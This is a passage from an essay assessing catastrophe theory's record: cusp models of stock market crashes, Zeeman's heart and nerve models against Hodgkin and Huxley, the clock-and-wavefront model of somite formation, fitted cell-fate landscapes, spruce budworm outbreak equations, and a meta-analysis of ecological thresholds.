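Cobb's density assumes that the strength of random disturbances, or volatility, is constant, but markets are calmer in some months than in others. *Realizing stock market crashes* (Barunik and Kukacka, 2013) first tested how much this matters by simulating 100 series of returns from a known cusp. When volatility was constant, the estimates were close to the true values. For example, one parameter in the splitting factor had a true value of −1 and an average estimate of −1.02. When volatility varied, the average estimate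 was −5.4.

They therefore divided each day's return by that day's volatility, which they calculated as the square root of the sum of the day's squared five-minute returns. A fall of 3% on a day with 1% volatility counts as −3, while a fall of 6% on a day with 3% volatility counts as only −2. Their data covered 6,739 trading days from February 1984 to November 2010. They kept the two earlier measures and added the daily change in total trading volume, which could affect both control variables.

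| S&P 500 returns | straight line | logistic curve | cusp with Zeeman's roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–2010, unadjusted | 15,666 | 11,359 | 16,420 |
| 1984–2010, adjusted | 15,313 | 11,851 | 9,534 |
| half a year around the 1987 crash, adjusted | 441 | 252 | 220 |
| half a year around the 2008 crash, adjusted | 395 | 224 | 246 |

The adjustment turned the cusp from the worst of the three models into the best for the whole period. It was also the best model for 1987, but not for 2008, when a more flexible version only matched the logistic curve. Barunik and Kukacka suggest that an outside cause, the collapse of the housing market, may explain the falls of 2008. Still, four of the six largest one-day falls in their data happened that year, so the cusp had no advantage in the period with most of the crashes.

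They also fitted the models to half-year samples, each starting a month after the last. The cusp did better until about 2003, no better or much worse from then until 2009, and slightly better afterwards. The 2001 crash therefore falls in a period when the cusp did better, which contradicts the earlier study. The method can classify the same crash as internal or external depending on how the researcher treats volatility, so it is not a reliable guide to the crash's cause.

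The cusp model's success over the whole period is also weaker evidence for two stable states than it seems. In the winning model, the constant part of the splitting factor is −1.33, and on an ordinary day the other terms are too small to bring it above zero, so this cusp usually has only one stable state. The logistic curve explained more of the variation in returns, 82% against 77%, so the cusp may have beaten it because its scatter has a different shape. A separate test found no significant sign of multiple peaks in most of the half-year samples.

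One result suggests that the fitting program didn't always find the best constants. When Barunik and Kukacka let both measures affect both control variables, the likelihood of the adjusted data for the whole period fell, although adding constants should never worsen the best fit.

The adjustment also removes much of the size of the crash that the model has to explain, because the crash itself raised that day's volatility. Black Monday's fall, the worst in the history of the index, was 22.9% on the logarithmic scale used in the study, and the highest volatility on any day was 7.6%. The adjusted fall was therefore at least 3, and it can't have been more than 5.2, the largest adjusted fall in the data. Even the largest possible figure is smaller than the largest adjusted rise, which was 5.5. The method can still show whether returns split into two groups relative to the day's volatility.

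Neither study tried the harder comparison with a mixture, in this case of market days with mostly good news and days with mostly bad.

### No warning before a crash

None of these models gave a warning before a crash. Barunik and Vosvrda wrote that whether a cusp could provide an early indication "still remains to be answered". Both studies estimated their constants from periods that included the crashes, and used trading measures from the same day as the return. To test for a warning, a researcher would have to use only data up to Friday 16 October 1987 and check whether the model gave a large fall on the following Monday an unusually high probability.

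False alarms would be a serious problem. A model that flagged 1% of the 6,739 days would raise about 67 alarms. Even if it flagged all six of the largest falls, 61 of the alarms, or 91%, would be false.

It would be hard to predict the date of a crash even with a correct version of Zeeman's model. He wrote that a crash could start with "any event that reduces demand enough", and such an event may come from outside the market. At most, the model could indicate how large a drop in demand the market could withstand, and only after someone had measured C and located the edge of the cusp.

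## Heartbeats, nerve impulses and embryos: what biology rejected and what it kept

In Zeeman's market model, a sudden jump alters the slow variables that caused it. He had used the same design in 1972 to describe the heart and the nerves. Physiologists had been measuring both for decades and had their own equations, so Zeeman had to compete with an established theory.

### A heartbeat around two folds

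Zeeman published the two models in *Biological Processes in Living Systems*, the volume of Waddington's proceedings that also described the rubber-band machine. He began with three properties that heart muscle and nerves share: a stable resting state, a threshold for triggering an action, and a return to rest. A heart muscle fibre contracts when an electrical wave from the pacemaker reaches it, stays contracted for about a fifth of a second, and then relaxes abruptly. A nerve returns to rest more smoothly.

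In the notation used so far for the cusp, the heart model is

ε dx/dt = −(x³ − x − a)

da/dt = x₀ − x

(Zeeman gave his slow variable the opposite sign.) Here x is the fibre's length relative to a midpoint, a stands for its electrochemical state, and ε is a small positive number that makes x change much faster than a. In the first equation, x moves quickly to a stable state of a cusp whose splitting factor is fixed at 1. In the second, a changes slowly, in a direction that depends on whether the fibre is longer or shorter than its resting length x₀.

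If x₀ is 1, the fibre rests at x = 1 and a = 0, and a single beat goes as follows.

| stage | a | x |
|---|---|---|
| the pacemaker wave lowers a | 0 to −0.38 | 1 to 0.58 |
| the fibre contracts | −0.38 | 0.58 to −1.15 |
| it stays contracted while a rises | −0.38 to 0.38 | −1.15 to −0.58 |
| it relaxes | 0.38 | −0.58 to 1.15 |
| it recovers | 0.38 to 0 | 1.15 to 1 |

Both jumps are folds. If the wave lowers a only to −0.3, the relaxed state remains and the fibre recovers without contracting, so the model has a true threshold. If x₀ lies between −0.58 and 0.58, the fibre has no stable resting state and beats on its own, as pacemaker cells do.

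The model never uses the cusp point, because the splitting factor stays constant. Its equations weren't very new. Zeeman noted that they generalise those of Balthasar van der Pol, who studied electrical oscillators in the 1920s, and the biophysicist Richard FitzHugh had published a very similar system in 1961. *Geometric Desingularization of a Cusp Singularity in Slow–Fast Systems* (Broer, Kaper and Krupa, 2013) describes the heart model as a simple caricature that more realistic models have since surpassed.

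Zeeman's model reproduces the broad cycle of one of those realistic models, but not its brief voltage peak. The physiologist Denis Noble published the realistic model's equations in 1962 for Purkinje fibres, which conduct the electrical signal through the heart. Suckley and Biktashev (2003), in *Comparison of Asymptotics of Heart and Nerve Excitability*, sorted Noble's variables by speed and found a single slow one, as in Zeeman's model. With only one slow variable, the fibre has to jump back to rest. But the voltage in Noble's equations also shoots up to a peak before settling on a plateau, which takes at least two fast variables because a single one can only move straight towards its new stable state.

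### The nerve impulse and the way around the cusp

A nerve impulse is a spike of voltage that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels along the nerve fibre at 10 to 100 metres per second. At rest, the inside of the fibre is at about −65 millivolts relative to the outside. As the impulse passes, the voltage jumps to about +40 millivolts and then returns more slowly.

To get a sudden start and a smooth return, Zeeman let the splitting factor change as well:

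ε dx/dt = −(x³ − bx − a)

da/dt = 1 − b

db/dt = 2(x − b)

The resting state is x = 1, a = 0 and b = 1. If a stimulus pushes x past the hump at zero, x drops almost at once to about −1. Now x is well below b, so b falls, which causes a to increase. If b falls below zero in time, x can climb back around the cusp point without a jump.

Whether the return is smooth depends on where the impulse starts. If a stimulus changes only x, a is still 0 and b is still 1 after the drop, and the system doesn't get around the cusp when ε is very small. It reaches the edge with b at about 0.36, and x jumps from about −0.35 to 0.69. Suckley and Biktashev found a starting point (a = −0.25, b = 0.8) from which the path passes very close to the cusp point, and they noted that a small change there can turn a smooth return into a jump. Broer and colleagues later proved that the model has both kinds of return.

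The physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley had approached the same problem from the opposite direction in 1952. They held the voltage across the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre constant, so that no impulse could form, and measured the current that flowed. By repeating this at different voltages, and with different amounts of sodium outside the fibre, they separated the sodium current from the potassium current. Their equation for the voltage E adds up the measured parts:

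C dE/dt = 36n⁴(−12 − E) + 120m³h(115 − E) + 0.3(10.6 − E)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and E is in millivolts above rest. The terms on the right are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak. The variables n, m and h range from 0 to 1 and describe how readily the membrane lets potassium and sodium through. Each moves towards a value that depends on the voltage, at a speed that Hodgkin and Huxley also took from their measurements. They calculated what an impulse should look like only after they had worked these out.

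Zeeman offered his model as an alternative to these equations, and it suggested a different underlying chemistry. He wanted to model the nerve's dynamics, which he considered relatively simple, and leave out the complicated biochemistry. He fitted a quantitative version to Hodgkin and Huxley's data and calculated that an impulse should travel at 21.9 metres per second. The measured speed was 21.2, and Hodgkin and Huxley had calculated 18.8. Their result is more impressive despite being less accurate, because they took their constants from experiments in which no impulse travelled.

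Sussmann and Zahler denied that the nerve model agreed with experiments well enough to rival Hodgkin and Huxley's. Stewart and Alexander Woodcock, who had both written to *Nature* in support of catastrophe theory, published a detailed study of Zeeman's equations in 1981. A model of the dynamics need not reproduce every current. FitzHugh's doesn't, and researchers still use it to understand why nerves have a threshold. A defender could fairly give this answer to a complaint about missing chemistry, but it doesn't support Zeeman's more specific conjecture that a cusp causes the smooth return.

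According to Suckley and Biktashev, nobody published a direct test of this conjecture for 30 years. They tested it on Hodgkin and Huxley's equations. During an impulse, the voltage and m change quickly while n and h change slowly, so the nerve does have the two slow variables that Zeeman needed. But when they made the fast variables a thousand times faster, the return turned into a jump. If the path went around a cusp, the return would have stayed smooth however large the difference in speed became.

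They also looked for the cusp and found none at the standard values of the constants. One appeared when they raised the voltage at which the leak current is zero from 10.6 to 25 millivolts, a change they considered physiologically possible. Even then, the impulse did not go around the cusp, and the return still included a jump. Suckley and Biktashev (2002), in *The Asymptotic Structure of the Hodgkin-Huxley Equations*, had reached much the same result after grouping the variables by speed differently.

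The conjecture therefore fails for the equations it was meant to explain. The return in Hodgkin and Huxley's model is gradual because the speeds of the variables are not very far apart, and a theory that treats some variables as infinitely fast does not reproduce the gradual return.

### Thom's boundaries and Crick's objection

Thom was more interested in embryos. He proposed that the chemistry of a cell can settle into one of several stable regimes, each corresponding to a type of tissue. In his account, a boundary between tissues is a catastrophe, where one regime gives way to another, and the control variables are the cell's position in the embryo and the time. He tried to match particular catastrophes to steps in development, such as gastrulation, when part of the embryo folds inwards.

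The cusp with b = 3 shows how this could work. Suppose every cell in a strip of tissue starts in the lower state, and a chemical signal then sets a to values that rise evenly from −3 at one end to 3 at the other. Under the delay rule, cells where a is above 2 jump to the upper state. Two neighbours on either side of that point now have states of −1 and 2, although they receive almost the same signal. If the signal fades until a is zero everywhere, they settle at −1.73 and 1.73, so the boundary between them remains after the signal has gone.

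Embryos need something of this sort, because cells usually keep their type long after the signal that set it has gone. But the example doesn't identify the chemical that carries the signal or predict where the boundary will lie, so an embryologist would not know from it what to inject or remove.

Thom and Crick clashed over this at Waddington's conferences. In his memoir *What Mad Pursuit*, Crick recalled that Thom disparaged what he did understand of science as "Anglo-Saxon". Thom regarded molecular biology as a collection of anecdotes without general laws. He admired theories such as the anthropologists' account of marriage rules. Deakin gives the example of the Kariera of north-western Australia, who have four clans. A man may marry into only one of the other clans. His children belong to a third, and his sons' children return to his own. A few algebraic rules summarise this system, but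 they do not explain why the Kariera have it when their neighbours have another.

Thom's theory could explain an embryo in the sense of fitting it into an orderly classification, but it couldn't explain what causes a cell to change, which is what Crick wanted to know. Thom's comparison of the genetic code to the alphabet of an unknown language didn't help his case either. Deakin points out that once scholars could read the Hittite script, they recognised the language as Indo-European and translated it.

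Thom was right, however, that a list of genes is not enough to explain why a boundary is sharp. A biologist also has to know how the genes affect one another, since a system with strong feedback can have several stable states. Thom weakened this argument by questioning whether science needed experimental validation at all. *René Thom, catastrophe theorist, in the spotlight* calls biologists' reactions violent but "often justified", and Thom later accepted many of the criticisms of his theory.

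### A clock and a moving front

Zeeman made his best contribution to biology with the experimental embryologist Jonathan Cooke. They wanted to explain somites, the blocks of tissue that form in pairs from head to tail along an embryo's back and later give rise to the vertebrae and skeletal muscles. Nearly all members of a species have the same number of somites. Smaller embryos reach that number by making each somite from fewer cells.

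Most models of the time could not explain this. If each somite had a fixed length, a smaller embryo would have fewer of them. Cooke and Zeeman (1976), in *A clock and wavefront model*, proposed that every cell in the unsegmented tissue contains an oscillator, and that neighbouring oscillators run in step. In their model, a front also moves slowly from head to tail, and the cells it reaches undergo a rapid change that prepares them to form a somite. The oscillator alternately blocks and permits this change, so the front advances in steps and all the cells it has passed during one cycle change together.

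If the oscillator has a period T and the front moves at a speed v, each somite has the length

S = vT

If the front takes a time D to travel the whole length L of the body, v is L/D, and the number of somites is

N = L/S = D/T

The number of somites does not depend on the embryo's length. Suppose the front takes 75 hours to travel along the body and the clock has a period of 90 minutes. An embryo 5 mm long then forms 50 somites of 0.1 mm each, and one 4 mm long forms 50 somites of 0.08 mm each. For this to happen, the front must move more slowly in the smaller embryo, which would form only 40 somites if the speed were the same. Cooke and Zeeman therefore assumed that a gradient along the body sets the time at which each cell is due to change, and that this gradient stretches or shrinks with the embryo.

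The catastrophe in the model is the rapid change in each cell. Zeeman had argued earlier that whenever a uniform tissue smoothly develops into two types, the boundary between them will typically form in one place, move through the tissue and then stop. Sussmann and Zahler attacked this work along with his other biological models. The weak point of Zeeman's argument is the word "typically". A generic boundary has to move, but the theorem does not determine how far, and a movement of less than the width of a cell would be useless for making somites. The embryologist Ruth Bellairs and several colleagues, though, wrote to *Nature* in support of the theory in 1977.

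The more serious problem for the clock-and-wavefront model was that nobody had found a clock. In *Mechanisms of vertebrate segmentation*, Keynes and Stern (1988) were still weighing the model against other explanations, including one based on the cell division cycle. Briefly heating chick embryos sometimes produced several defects, spaced six or seven somites apart. Claudio Stern and his colleagues took this as a sign that the rhythm was set by the cell division cycle, which lasts about as long as six or seven somites take to form.

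### The gene that switched on every 90 minutes

In 1997 Isabelle Palmeirim, Olivier Pourquié and their colleagues found the clock in chick embryos. The activity of a gene called *c-hairy1* in the unsegmented tissue seemed to differ from one embryo to the next. To find out whether it was changing over time, they cut embryos in half along the midline, preserved one half at once and kept the other alive longer. The two halves showed different patterns, but the original pattern returned after 90 minutes, the time a chick takes to form one pair of somites.

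Waves of activity appeared to sweep along the tissue, but the cells were not moving with them, and isolated pieces of tissue kept up the rhythm. Each cell was switching the gene on and off by itself. Cooke and Zeeman had proposed this 21 years before anyone saw it. Reviews such as *Clock work somite* then reconsidered the older models in light of the molecular evidence.

Evidence for the front followed in 2001, when Julien Dubrulle and colleagues worked with the protein FGF8, which is most abundant near the tail and keeps cells there immature. As the embryo grows, the point at which FGF8 becomes too weak to do this moves towards the tail. The researchers placed a bead soaked in the protein beside the tissue on one side of a chick embryo. On that side, up to six or seven somites in front of the bead were too small, a single one behind it was too large, and after that the two sides matched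 again. This fits S = vT. The bead slowed the front, so the front covered less tissue in each cycle, then caught up once it had passed the bead.

Changing the clock also has the effect that the formula implies. In 2010 Christian Schröter and Andrew Oates described a zebrafish mutant with a slower clock, which forms fewer and longer segments. Corn snakes have more than 300 somites, and their clock runs unusually fast compared with the growth of the embryo. The human clock has a period of about five hours in stem cells, and mutations in one of its genes, *HES7*, cause malformed vertebrae.

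Biologists have revised the model considerably since 1976. They now know that several signals set the position of the front and that the clock slows down in cells as the front approaches, so the two parts are less separate than Cooke and Zeeman imagined. A 2014 experiment by Ana Dias, Stern and colleagues also seriously challenged the claim that clock and front together determine the size of somites. They treated chick tissue that would not normally form somites with the protein Noggin, and it formed many at the same time, without any cycling of the clock genes. These somites were of normal size and shape, but they weren't divided into front and rear halves, which nerves need to grow out in the right places. The clock may thus be needed more for the order, timing and inner structure of somites than for their size.

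The clock is the part of the model that survived best, but Thom's theorem does not cover it, because an oscillator never settles at a minimum. The formulas for S and N do not require a catastrophe either, only a front that moves at a certain speed.

The idea of a sudden change has since returned in a more modest form. In 2007 Albert Goldbeter, Didier Gonze and Pourquié modelled how FGF8 and retinoic acid, a signal from the opposite direction, suppress each other. In their equations, cells in part of the tissue have two stable states and can switch abruptly from one to the other. The model again has a pair of folds, but they follow from a known interaction between two chemicals, and an experimenter can look for the switch by changing either chemical.

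### Landscapes fitted to cells

Waddington had compared a developing cell to a ball that rolls down a landscape of branching valleys, each leading to a different type of tissue. Thom developed his potentials partly to describe this picture mathematically. David Rand, a mathematician at Zeeman's old university, Warwick, is part of a group that has returned to the idea with much better data. The group also includes the physicist Eric Siggia and the developmental biologist James Briscoe.

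The usual objection to such a landscape is that nobody has shown cells have a potential. In 2021 Rand, Siggia and colleagues answered it with results that Smale, who reviewed Zeeman's papers, had helped to establish in the 1960s. A large class of systems that always settle into a stable state, instead of cycling, can be described by a Lyapunov function even if they lack a strict potential. The modeller must also specify how the landscape is stretched in different directions, because a cell need not take the steepest path down. The group used this approach to list the ways a cell can choose between three states when two control variables change.

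Siggia and Francis Corson had already tried the method in 2012 on the vulva of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which develops from a row of six cells. Each cell can adopt one of three fates, depending on the signals EGF, from a nearby "anchor" cell, and Notch, from its neighbours. They gave the landscape three valleys, one for each fate, and let the two signals tilt it. They fitted the constants to the proportions of cells that adopted each fate in normal and mutant worms, and in worms whose anchor cell had been destroyed with a laser at a known time.

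The model then predicted the proportions expected when two mutations are combined. Geneticists had interpreted some of these crosses as evidence that the two signals suppress each other. In the model the signals add up, and the apparent suppression comes from the shape of the landscape. In 2017 Corson and Siggia identified combinations of signals at which a cell is close to all three fates, so a small change in one signal should greatly alter the effect of the other. The model correctly predicted the results of experiments near these points.

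The most thorough test so far used mouse stem cells. In 2022 Meritxell Sáez, Briscoe, Rand, Siggia and their colleagues exposed cells in a dish to different combinations of two signals, FGF and WNT, for different lengths of time. Over several days they measured marker proteins in many individual cells, used these to sort the cells into types, and recorded how the proportions of nerve and muscle precursors changed. They then used a statistical search to find landscapes that reproduced these proportions. The fitted landscape accurately predicted what cells would become under combinations of signals not used in the fitting.

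The prison model lacked this kind of test. The experimenters set the control variables, so an outcome could not influence its supposed cause, and they checked the predictions against new data. The success is limited because the new combinations involved the same signals and the same kind of cell, and because a dish is much simpler than an embryo, where cells also move and send signals to one another.

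The study also found two ways for a cell to choose between two fates. In one, the cell sits in a valley between two others and leaves when the barrier on one side or the other disappears, which is an ordinary fold. In the other, the valley has only one exit, and the signals determine which of two further valleys the path from it leads to. When that path flips from one to the other, no stable state appears or vanishes, so this decision is not on Thom's list.

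## Spruce budworm outbreaks: a jump derived from a mechanism, then checked in the field

When Corson and Siggia modelled the worm's vulva, they decided beforehand that the landscape should have three valleys. Ecologists who studied the spruce budworm, a forest insect, instead derived two stable states from equations for how fast the insects multiply and how fast birds eat them.

The budworm is a moth whose caterpillars eat the needles of balsam fir and spruce in eastern North America. Its population can be almost undetectable for decades and then reach hundreds of caterpillars per branch. The outbreak that began in the mid-1970s severely defoliated nearly 52 million hectares of eastern Canada, according to *Paradigms in Eastern Spruce Budworm* (Pureswaran, Johns and colleagues, 2016), a review of a century of research.

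### A fold drawn from a description

An earlier paper on budworm, Jones's *The Application of Catastrophe Theory to Ecological Systems* (1975), started from the shape and used only a short description of the outbreaks. Budworm are rare for 40 to 70 years, then become 100,000 times as dense within three or four years. They strip the new foliage, and after another four or five years most of the trees are dead.

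Dixon Jones, an ecologist at the University of British Columbia, hypothesised that the outbreak was a catastrophic jump. The state variable was the density of larvae and the control variable was F, a "qualitative measure" of the foliage. Jones drew a curve with two folds. As the forest matures, F rises until the low-density state vanishes and the population jumps to the high-density one. The larvae then eat the foliage, which lowers F until the high-density state vanishes too.

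Under this model, thinning the forest could keep F below the upper fold. Near that fold, a small number of moths flying in from elsewhere could set off an outbreak. Spraying would end an outbreak only if it pushed budworm density below the unstable state, and foresters who sprayed every year without doing so would have to keep spraying indefinitely. Jones thought this was already happening in much of eastern Canada.

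But a forester could not have worked out how many trees to remove, because F had no units. Jones wrote that F's "exact interpretation is not important at this stage" and that users of the theory never need to know what the potential is. The report did check the model against a detailed computer simulation that had no connection with catastrophe theory, and the simulation had the same underlying structure. Agreement between two models does not show that either matches a real forest, but the war model was never tested even that much.

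### Growth against predation

Ludwig, Jones and Holling (1978), in *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems*, replaced the drawn curve with an equation. Donald Ludwig, a mathematician, wrote the first version after hearing a one-hour lecture that contained no numbers. In slightly different notation, it is

dB/dt = gB(1 − B/K) − PB²/(h² + B²)

Here B is the number of larvae per acre. The first term is logistic growth, in which the population grows at a rate g when food is plentiful and stops growing at K, the number that the foliage can feed. The second term is the number of larvae that predators, mainly birds, eat. They can eat at most P per year, because they are full when budworm is abundant, and they eat half that number when the density is h. B is squared because birds ignore budworm while it is scarce and learn to search for it as it becomes common.

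Measuring density in units of h leaves only two constants. With u = B/h, r = gh/P and q = K/h, any equilibrium other than zero satisfies

r(1 − u/q) = u/(1 + u²)

So u is the scaled density of budworm, q is the highest density that the food can support, and r compares the insects' growth with the predators' appetite. The left side is the growth rate per insect, a straight line that falls from r to zero at u = q. The right side is the risk of being eaten. It rises to a maximum of ½ at u = 1 and then declines, because full birds are a smaller danger to each insect. The line can cross this hump once or three times. For q = 10, the equilibria are:

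| r | low stable density | unstable density | high stable density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.32 | none | none |
| 0.38 | 0.44 | 4.78 | 4.78 (vanishing) |
| 0.40 | 0.46 | 3.69 | 5.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.68 | 2.00 | 7.32 |
| 0.56 | 1.14 (vanishing) | 1.14 | 7.72 |
| 0.60 | none | none | 7.93 |

As r increases, the density rises gradually to 1.14. When r passes about 0.56, predators can no longer contain the insects and the density jumps to 7.72. If r then decreases, the outbreak continues until r falls to about 0.38, when the density collapses from 4.78 to 0.44.

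At each jump the line just touches the hump, so the two have the same height and the same slope. Solving these two conditions gives

r = 2u³/(1 + u²)² and q = 2u³/(u² − 1)

These formulas trace the bifurcation set. Its two branches meet in a cusp at q = 3√3 (about 5.2) and r ≈ 0.65. Below that value of q, there is only one stable density for each r, so the density does not jump as r changes.

### Why the fold is a result

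Nobody had to assume a potential for this model. A rate equation with a single variable always has one, which comes from integrating the equation. Here it is

V(u) = u − arctan u − ru²/2 + ru³/(3q)

No one had to choose the variables for the axes, either. Birds search branches rather than acres of land, so h is proportional to total branch area. K is also proportional to branch area, so as the forest grows, q stays constant while r increases in proportion to that area. This gives Jones's vague F a definition and a unit.

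Biologists can estimate each constant separately. In good conditions the budworm multiplies 4.56-fold in a year, so g is ln 4.56, or 1.52. Predators eat up to 43,200 larvae per acre per year, and half that many when there are 1.11 larvae per branch. A branch can feed about 335 larvae, and a mature forest has 25,440 branches per acre. From these figures,

q = 335/1.11 = 302

r = 1.52 × 1.11 × 25,440/43,200 = 0.99 in a mature forest

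When q is 302, the upward jump comes at an r of 0.50, so an outbreak should begin when the forest has about half its mature branch area. If q had been 4, or if r had never exceeded 0.3, the same equation would have predicted no outbreaks. Ludwig and colleagues also tried rougher values of the kind an experienced naturalist might guess, which put q between 50 and 300 and r in a mature forest between 1.07 and 3.84. Those values also imply outbreaks.

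The assumptions about predators can also be wrong, and field biologists can check them. If birds hunted budworm just as keenly when it was scarce, each insect would face the greatest danger at the lowest densities, and the only low stable state would be zero. The long quiet period, in which a few budworm survive, depends on birds learning to hunt them as they become more common.

Ludwig and colleagues cited Thom's theorem, from catastrophe theory, to support their view that the exact formulas didn't matter as long as the curves had the right general shape. The theorem is local, so this use of it is fair near the cusp point, but a q of 302 is 58 times the value there. The positions of the jumps in a real forest come from the equation and the measurements.

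Those positions create a difficulty, because at q = 302 the high state doesn't vanish until r falls to 0.013, by which time the forest would have lost about 97% of the branch area it had when the outbreak began. Further equations for the trees suggested how this might happen. Trees can replace lost energy only up to a maximum rate, relative to their reserves, and a forest can survive a lasting outbreak only if the larvae consume energy at less than a quarter of that rate. Ludwig and colleagues estimated that they consume it at 0.71 of that rate, so the trees die and then the insects do too. Their calculated cycle ended in year 43, close to the real interval of about 40 years.

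That agreement is encouraging but not independent of earlier modelling. For convenience, Ludwig and colleagues took many of their final values from the detailed simulation, which they treated as a "surrogate for the real world", and they compared the finished cycle with the same simulation. The simulation was based mainly on the Green River Project, an intensive field study in northern New Brunswick that began in 1945. Whether wild budworm have two stable densities was still an open question.

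### Royama's challenge

In *Population Dynamics of the Spruce Budworm Choristoneura Fumiferana* (1984), the entomologist T. Royama reexamined the Green River data and reached a different explanation of outbreaks from the 1978 model's. Royama found that populations in New Brunswick had risen and fallen more or less regularly for two centuries, with an average period of 35 years. The main cause was a slow change in how many of the older larvae survived. Parasitoids, insects whose young grow inside the larvae and kill them, were partly responsible, and disease probably was too. Royama excluded predation and food shortage as causes of the cycle, whereas the 1978 model relies on them to hold populations in the low and high states.

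The disagreement depends largely on an assumption about parasites. Ludwig and colleagues reasoned that parasites search too slowly to multiply quickly during an outbreak, so the model could treat parasites like birds, as a danger that levels off. If parasitoids instead multiply after a delay, they can bring an outbreak down several years later without a second stable state.

A smooth cycle of this type can look very much like a switch. For illustration, let x be the base-10 logarithm of budworm density relative to its long-run level, and suppose that in year t

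x(t) = 1.968x(t − 1) − x(t − 2)

The negative term could represent enemies whose numbers depend on how many budworm there were earlier. The only equilibrium is x = 0, but a population that starts elsewhere oscillates around it with a period of 35 years. If x swings between −2.5 and 2.5, the density varies 100,000-fold. In each cycle it spends about 10 years above a tenth of its peak and about 20 years below a hundredth of it, so a forester would see a decade of damage and then hardly any insects. The population never has to grow more than 2.8-fold in a year, which budworm can easily do. But the rise that Jones described, 100,000-fold in three or four years, is too fast unless moths arrive from elsewhere, because a population that multiplies 4.56-fold in a good year would need more than seven years.

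The effect of arriving moths can distinguish the two theories. If there are two stable densities, a large enough influx should push a quiet population past the unstable density between them and start an outbreak, as Jones had predicted. Royama found no evidence of this. Invasions sped up a rise only where the local larvae were already surviving well.

His alternative also had a gap. He had a strong case that the population cycled, but he could not fully explain why. Many larvae had died in the late 1950s without clear symptoms, so the most important cause of death in his account was a complex of unknown factors that he called "the fifth agent".

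Another objection is that outbreaks come every 35 to 40 years, while forests often need more than 70 years to regenerate. Pureswaran and colleagues therefore consider it unlikely that forest growth alone sets the timing. This objection is weaker against the 1978 model than against theories that require a mature forest, because outbreaks in the model start when branch area reaches half its mature level.

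### What later fieldwork found

Independent studies done during the peak and decline of the 1980s outbreak supported Royama's main claim that natural enemies drive a cycle. They also found that host tree quality mattered more than he had proposed.

Research on the early phase of outbreaks has since revived part of the older view. When budworm are very scarce, moths may fail to find mates, and natural enemies may kill a larger share of the population. Ecologists call this an Allee effect, in which a population grows more slowly, or shrinks, because it is small. A strong Allee effect creates an unstable threshold density that the population must exceed before it can increase, and immigrating moths may help it do so. This threshold is close to what Jones predicted and Royama denied, but it does not by itself establish a second stable state limited by food.

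In 2016 Pureswaran and colleagues concluded that there was "no broad consensus" after more than 65 years of intensive research. Recent work had supported parts of both theories, and parts of a still older theory that outbreaks result from forestry creating large, uniform stands of fir. The most important evidence is also the scarcest, because budworms are very hard to study when they are nearly undetectable. The longest surveys were also not designed to study what the insects do undisturbed. *Analysis of Spruce Bud Worm Outbreak Cycles in New Brunswick, Canada* (Royama, MacKinnon and colleagues, 2005) uses yearly counts that began in 1952, which foresters collected as part of an insecticide programme.

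Foresters need to know which theory is right, because each implies a different policy. If the low density is stable, it makes sense to find rising populations early and spray them back down. If the population will cycle anyway, it may be better to protect the most valuable trees until the outbreak ends. The question became urgent again after 2006, when an outbreak began in Quebec that grew from about 6,000 hectares to nearly 6.3 million by 2015.

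The 1978 equation may therefore be wrong about the budworm, or at best incomplete. *A model of an Outbreak* teaches a closely related model from 1979 but concedes that the model's biological background is "not very solid", since it omits parasites and disease. Even so, the equation was useful in a way that few of Zeeman's behavioural models were, because it attributed the jump to predators, food and branches, and Royama could check whether they produced it.

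### Thousands of experiments, few visible thresholds

By the later rounds of this dispute, many ecologists and policymakers expected ecosystems in general to have thresholds. In 2020 the ecologist Helmut Hillebrand and eight colleagues tested that expectation using 4,601 results from field experiments and observations. Other teams had already assembled these results for 36 meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies. Each result compared an ecosystem under pressure, such as warming, fertiliser, fishing or the loss of species, with an undisturbed one. The response was the logarithm of the ratio between the two ecosystems' values for a property such as plant growth.

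In *On using thresholds in addressing environmental change*, Hillebrand explained an advantage of this approach. Experimenters often apply more warming or fertiliser than ecosystems experience today, so their data extend into likely future conditions. This helps answer the objection, often raised when a study finds no threshold, that the pressure was still too weak to reach it.

If ecosystems have thresholds at different levels of pressure, then at intermediate levels some will have crossed theirs and others will not. The responses should become more spread out there, and if the jumps are large, they should form two groups. The team tested for both, and for any change at all:

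| question | sets of studies in which the answer was yes |
|---|---|
| Does the response change as the pressure increases? | 23 of 36 |
| Does the spread of responses change markedly? | 8 of 36 |
| Do the responses form two or more distinct groups? | 0 of 36 |

Of the eight sets whose spread changed, two had less spread under pressure, and three had more only at the most extreme level. The other three look like thresholds: mammals under changing land use, corals under warming, and the respiration of soil microbes under fertiliser. With 36 tests at the usual 5% error rate, about two would be positive by chance.

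Most ecosystems did respond to pressure, and even weak pressures sometimes had very large effects. Hillebrand and his colleagues concluded that gradual change with a lot of variation fits the data better than thresholds do. They recommended that environmental policy stop relying on thresholds, partly because a government waiting for one may overlook serious damage that occurs before it is reached.

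### Could the method have found them?

Reviewers of the study pointed out that a lack of evidence for thresholds is not evidence that there are none, and Hillebrand's team made their interpretation more cautious. Reviewers also questioned how sensitive the methods were, so the team tried them on simulated data in which they knew whether a threshold existed. They used nine scenarios, five of them with thresholds, and generated 1,000 data sets for each level of random variation. With no random variation, the three tests together identified the thresholds. As variation increased, the test for distinct groups soon failed completely, and the test for spread lost power quickly unless every ecosystem had the same threshold. The test for any change kept working, but it can't distinguish a threshold from a gradual trend.

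Distinct groups are hard to find because variation within each group can hide the difference between them. Two equally common, bell-shaped groups with the same standard deviation produce two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. If crossing a threshold halves plant growth, the natural logarithm of the ratio falls by 0.69, so the two peaks merge when the standard deviation is 0.35 or more. In the data, some responses were larger than fivefold even under the weakest pressures, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.8. A threshold would then have to change the outcome about fivefold to produce a second peak.

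The zero in the table is therefore weak evidence against thresholds in individual ecosystems, but much stronger evidence that policymakers can't derive a general safe limit from pooled data.

Four researchers, three of them at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, made the first of these points in a 2021 reply. They noted that there is good evidence for thresholds in particular ecosystems and that pooling many cases can hide them. They also argued that a threshold can be useful to policy even if nobody knows where it is, because people in experiments managed a shared resource more carefully when they knew a threshold existed. Hillebrand and his colleagues answered that managers of real ecosystems seldom know whether there is a threshold, and that official limits tend to become targets, as fishing quotas have.

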